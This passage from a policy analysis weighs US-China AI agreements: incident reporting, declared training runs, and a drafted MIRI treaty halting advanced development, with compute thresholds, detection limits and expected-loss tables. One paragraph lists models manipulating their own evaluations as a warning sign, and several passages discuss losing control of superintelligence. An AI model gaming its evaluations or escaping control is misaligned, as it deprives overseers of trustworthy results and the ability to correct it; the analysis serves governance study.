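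The rival could win the leader's consent with a concession in another area, since it has more to gain from the agreement than the leader has to lose. In this example, China might offer Washington something worth between 30 and 70, perhaps steadier exports of rare earths, which the Americans had already raised in September. No concession would be large enough for a government that expected its lead to become permanent.

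Trump has talked as though he expects that. Frudd reports that he said in November, "But whoever wins SI wins." In September he said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that a country in the lead does not "open it up". He may have been speaking partly for an audience, but taken at face value, his remarks conflict with Daley's condition about monopoly. They also suggest why he could agree to an incident channel, which does not reveal the state of American research.

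A better American argument for the exchange is that Washington would learn more from declarations than the other side would, because American AI is already more open. That advantage shrinks as American laboratories become more secretive, or if their most important work moves into classified projects.

China would have its own objections. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Washington could use a complete Chinese inventory to see how well these controls worked and where to tighten them. Beijing would be unwise to provide one without some promise about how the Americans would use it.

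Two countries also cannot run this system by themselves, because a Chinese developer could train a model on rented chips in a third country, where neither Washington nor Beijing inspects them. Daley acknowledges that a real system would need the cooperation of the other states that host chips, cloud services and parts of a distributed training run.

### What American and Chinese researchers could agree on

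On November 24, 2026, twelve researchers, including specialists from the US and China, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum. Shih and colleagues propose turning broad goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "test models before release" is too vague to verify. A checkable version might be that a developer completed a named set of tests before a given date, and that the model now in use is the one it tested.

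The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Earlier examples that seem to fit these labels are site inspections, cryptographic proofs about a computation, and monitoring devices attached to chips. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

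A paper by researchers does not commit either government, but it shows that people from both countries can discuss verification in the same terms, which Soviet and American diplomats sometimes struggled to do. It also fits what Bessent said he wanted from the dialogue. Governments already comparing how they test models could ask how each would prove it had run the tests, long before they agreed to count each other's chips.

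They could also add a brake to a system of declarations, based on the early warning signs that Wagman proposes. These include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations, and unusual growth in computing use. The last would be relatively easy to spot in the declarations. The other two occur inside a laboratory, so a company could hide them more easily than it could hide a data centre.

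Declarations without a brake would be better than no agreement if both countries fear surprise more than they value secrecy, monitoring gives warning during a run rather than after it, and officials can revise the threshold quickly. Judging by its public statements, Washington does not fear surprise more than it values secrecy.

### Halting the most advanced development

The most ambitious proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of more capable general AI until people can build it safely. The public could keep using existing systems.

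The draft would set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed under monitoring |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Only in registered, monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Banned |

An international technical body would track chips and check what the registered clusters computed. Members would first respond to a serious violation with measures such as trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack the facilities involved.

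The training limit is about a fortieth of the computing that Meta reported for the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the biggest models of 2024. At the speeds used earlier, 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about three days, and 100 chips in 289 days. Those 100 chips would draw about 0.1 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of the power of the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect. Sixteen chips would need almost five years, so the limit on unregistered clusters fits the training limit fairly well.

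Better algorithms would undo that fit. If training became three times as efficient each year, after two years 16 chips could match the banned capability in about 200 days. The draft's ban on research therefore partly protects its thresholds. But secret research is one of the hardest activities to detect, as earlier sections explained.

### The case for living with the gaps

People can support a halt without believing that inspectors would find every hundred-chip cluster. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a superintelligence, so the low limit leaves a margin between an illegal run and a catastrophic one. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train with current algorithms. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to train it, while a developer with a million chips in an unrestricted race would need about a month. Even if inspectors never found the cluster,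 the treaty might gain years for safety research, provided the ban on algorithmic research mostly held.

The danger also gives states a reason to comply. In Persuasion, an online magazine, Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in 2026 that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. He thinks no available technique would let people control such a system and that it could cause human extinction. If governments believed this, they would be in the assurance game described earlier, and most of them would need little monitoring.

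The risk of extinction would also justify inspections that states would otherwise refuse. Losing trade secrets or revealing where the army rents its computing power would be a serious harm, but a much smaller one than the death of everyone in the country. Miotti also considers monitoring practical, and notes that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

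Miotti wants governments to act quickly because he expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to eventually make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness. It says the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. It also acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

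### The case against a halt

Enforcement is hardest against the countries that matter most. The coalition could deny chips to a small state that has no chip industry. China is trying to build a complete industry, though Bessent thinks it is many years behind, and no other country could deny the United States its own companies' designs. China might therefore conclude that the penalties would hurt it more than the United States.

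An attack on a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war. A threat to attack is therefore credible only if the attacker fears the AI system more than the war and the other side knows this. As in Gan's model, a government might prefer to tolerate the violation. A possible defence of the draft is that an unenforced treaty would still slow most developers, but this defence is weaker if the developer that continues is a superpower.

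Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to nuclear non-proliferation, and notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But that is a record of states not using weapons they already had, and several states, including North Korea, built their first bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. If merely building a superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, as he argues, a ban would have to prevent building much more reliably than the treaty did.

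**Concentrated power** is a separate worry. An organisation that knew the location of every significant cluster and could forbid lines of research would have unusual authority over science and business. The United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, would also have a large say in what everyone else could develop, and smaller countries might see the treaty as a way to preserve those two countries' lead. Supporters can answer that the winner of a race to superintelligence would have far more power than any inspectorate. That is true if someone can control the system. If nobody can, the worry about concentrated power matters much less.

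**Lost benefits** are the drawback politicians notice first. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" AI rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. People who expect AI to speed up medicine can make a better argument, based on the lives it could save. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could save a tenth of them, a halt that delayed it by ten years would result in 60 million preventable deaths.

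With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The halt in this example would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than three-quarters of a point. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone, and that a halt would make this much less likely, will find the cost easy to accept. Someone who puts the whole risk at half a point will not. (The calculation leaves out future generations, who would make extinction count for more, and the possibility that the treaty itself causes a war.)

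Covert projects would benefit from everyone else's restraint. In an open race, a secret team with 10,000 chips would soon fall behind companies with a hundred times as many. If lawful development stopped for five years, the same team could have the most advanced system in the world after fairly modest progress. The team would probably work for an army or an intelligence service, with no outside researchers to notice its mistakes.

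Even one missed project might be intolerable if it could give its owner lasting military dominance. For the reasons given earlier, a missed project would matter less if the main danger were loss of control.

A halt is therefore better than no agreement only if both leading governments fear losing control of AI more than falling behind, inspectors would find a secret project before it became dangerous, and members are willing to punish a major power. None of this looks likely in late 2026, when each government still promises its public that it will lead in AI.

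### How much each agreement can afford to miss

This example compares the three agreements on one scale, with the expected loss under no agreement again set at 100. It excludes violations that monitoring finds in time. The figures in the first two columns are illustrative and include the cost of the agreement.

| Agreement | Loss if both sides keep it | Loss if the rival secretly breaks it | Highest chance of a missed violation it can bear |
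|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 98 | 101 | 67% |
| Declared training runs | 85 | 110 | 60% |
| Halt | 40 | 220 | 33% |

If the chance of a missed violation is 20%, the expected losses are about 99 with incident reporting, 90 with declarations and 76 with a halt, so the halt is easily the best choice. If the chance is 40%, the losses are about 99, 95 and 112, so declarations are best and the halt is worse than no agreement. Declarations become better than the halt when the chance rises above about 29%. Incident reporting never does much harm in this example, but it never reduces the loss by more than 2%.

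In practice, a missed violation would be most likely under a halt, the agreement that can least tolerate one. Inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than under a system of declarations, and to detect forbidden research. The gain from cheating would also be larger, because everyone else has stopped.

However, these figures are for a government that mainly fears its rival. For a government that mainly fears losing control of AI, a secret project does less harm relative to a full race. If the loss from a broken halt were 120 instead of 220, the halt would be worth signing, and the best of the three agreements, up to a 75% chance of a missed violation. People who agree about the quality of the monitoring can therefore disagree about whether to sign.

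Weak agreements can tolerate serious flaws because governments rely on them for little. A government that chooses one for that reason avoids the risk of being cheated but still faces most of the original danger. It could use the time to prepare for a stronger agreement. For instance, the domestic reporting rules that an incident channel needs would give officials practice in collecting sensitive information from AI companies, and a system of declarations would require the chip inventory that a halt depends on.

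| | Incident reporting | Declared training runs | Halt to advanced development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | US-China channel, 2026 | Daley's test case | MIRI draft, 2025 |
| **Danger it addresses** | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Surprise at a rival's new system | Losing control of superintelligence |
| **What someone must check** | Nothing, though companies must report to their own governments | Declared runs, and the absence of large undeclared ones | Almost all AI chips, how owners use them, and research |
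| **Worst flaw** | Silence that has several possible explanations | Hidden clusters, and gains that need no large run | Small hidden clusters and secret research |
| **Harm if a party cheats** | Small: the honest side has given up little | Moderate: the honest side gives warning but gets none | Possibly extreme: the honest side has stopped |
| **Likely objectors** | Few, mainly over secrecy and mandatory reporting | The leading state, AI companies, and China over its chip inventory | Both governments, AI companies, militaries and states that fear domination |
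| **Better than no agreement if** | Some useful reports arrive and nobody over-reads silence | Neither side expects a lasting monopoly from a short lead, and warning comes during the run | Both sides fear loss of control more than defeat, and can find and stop a secret project in time |
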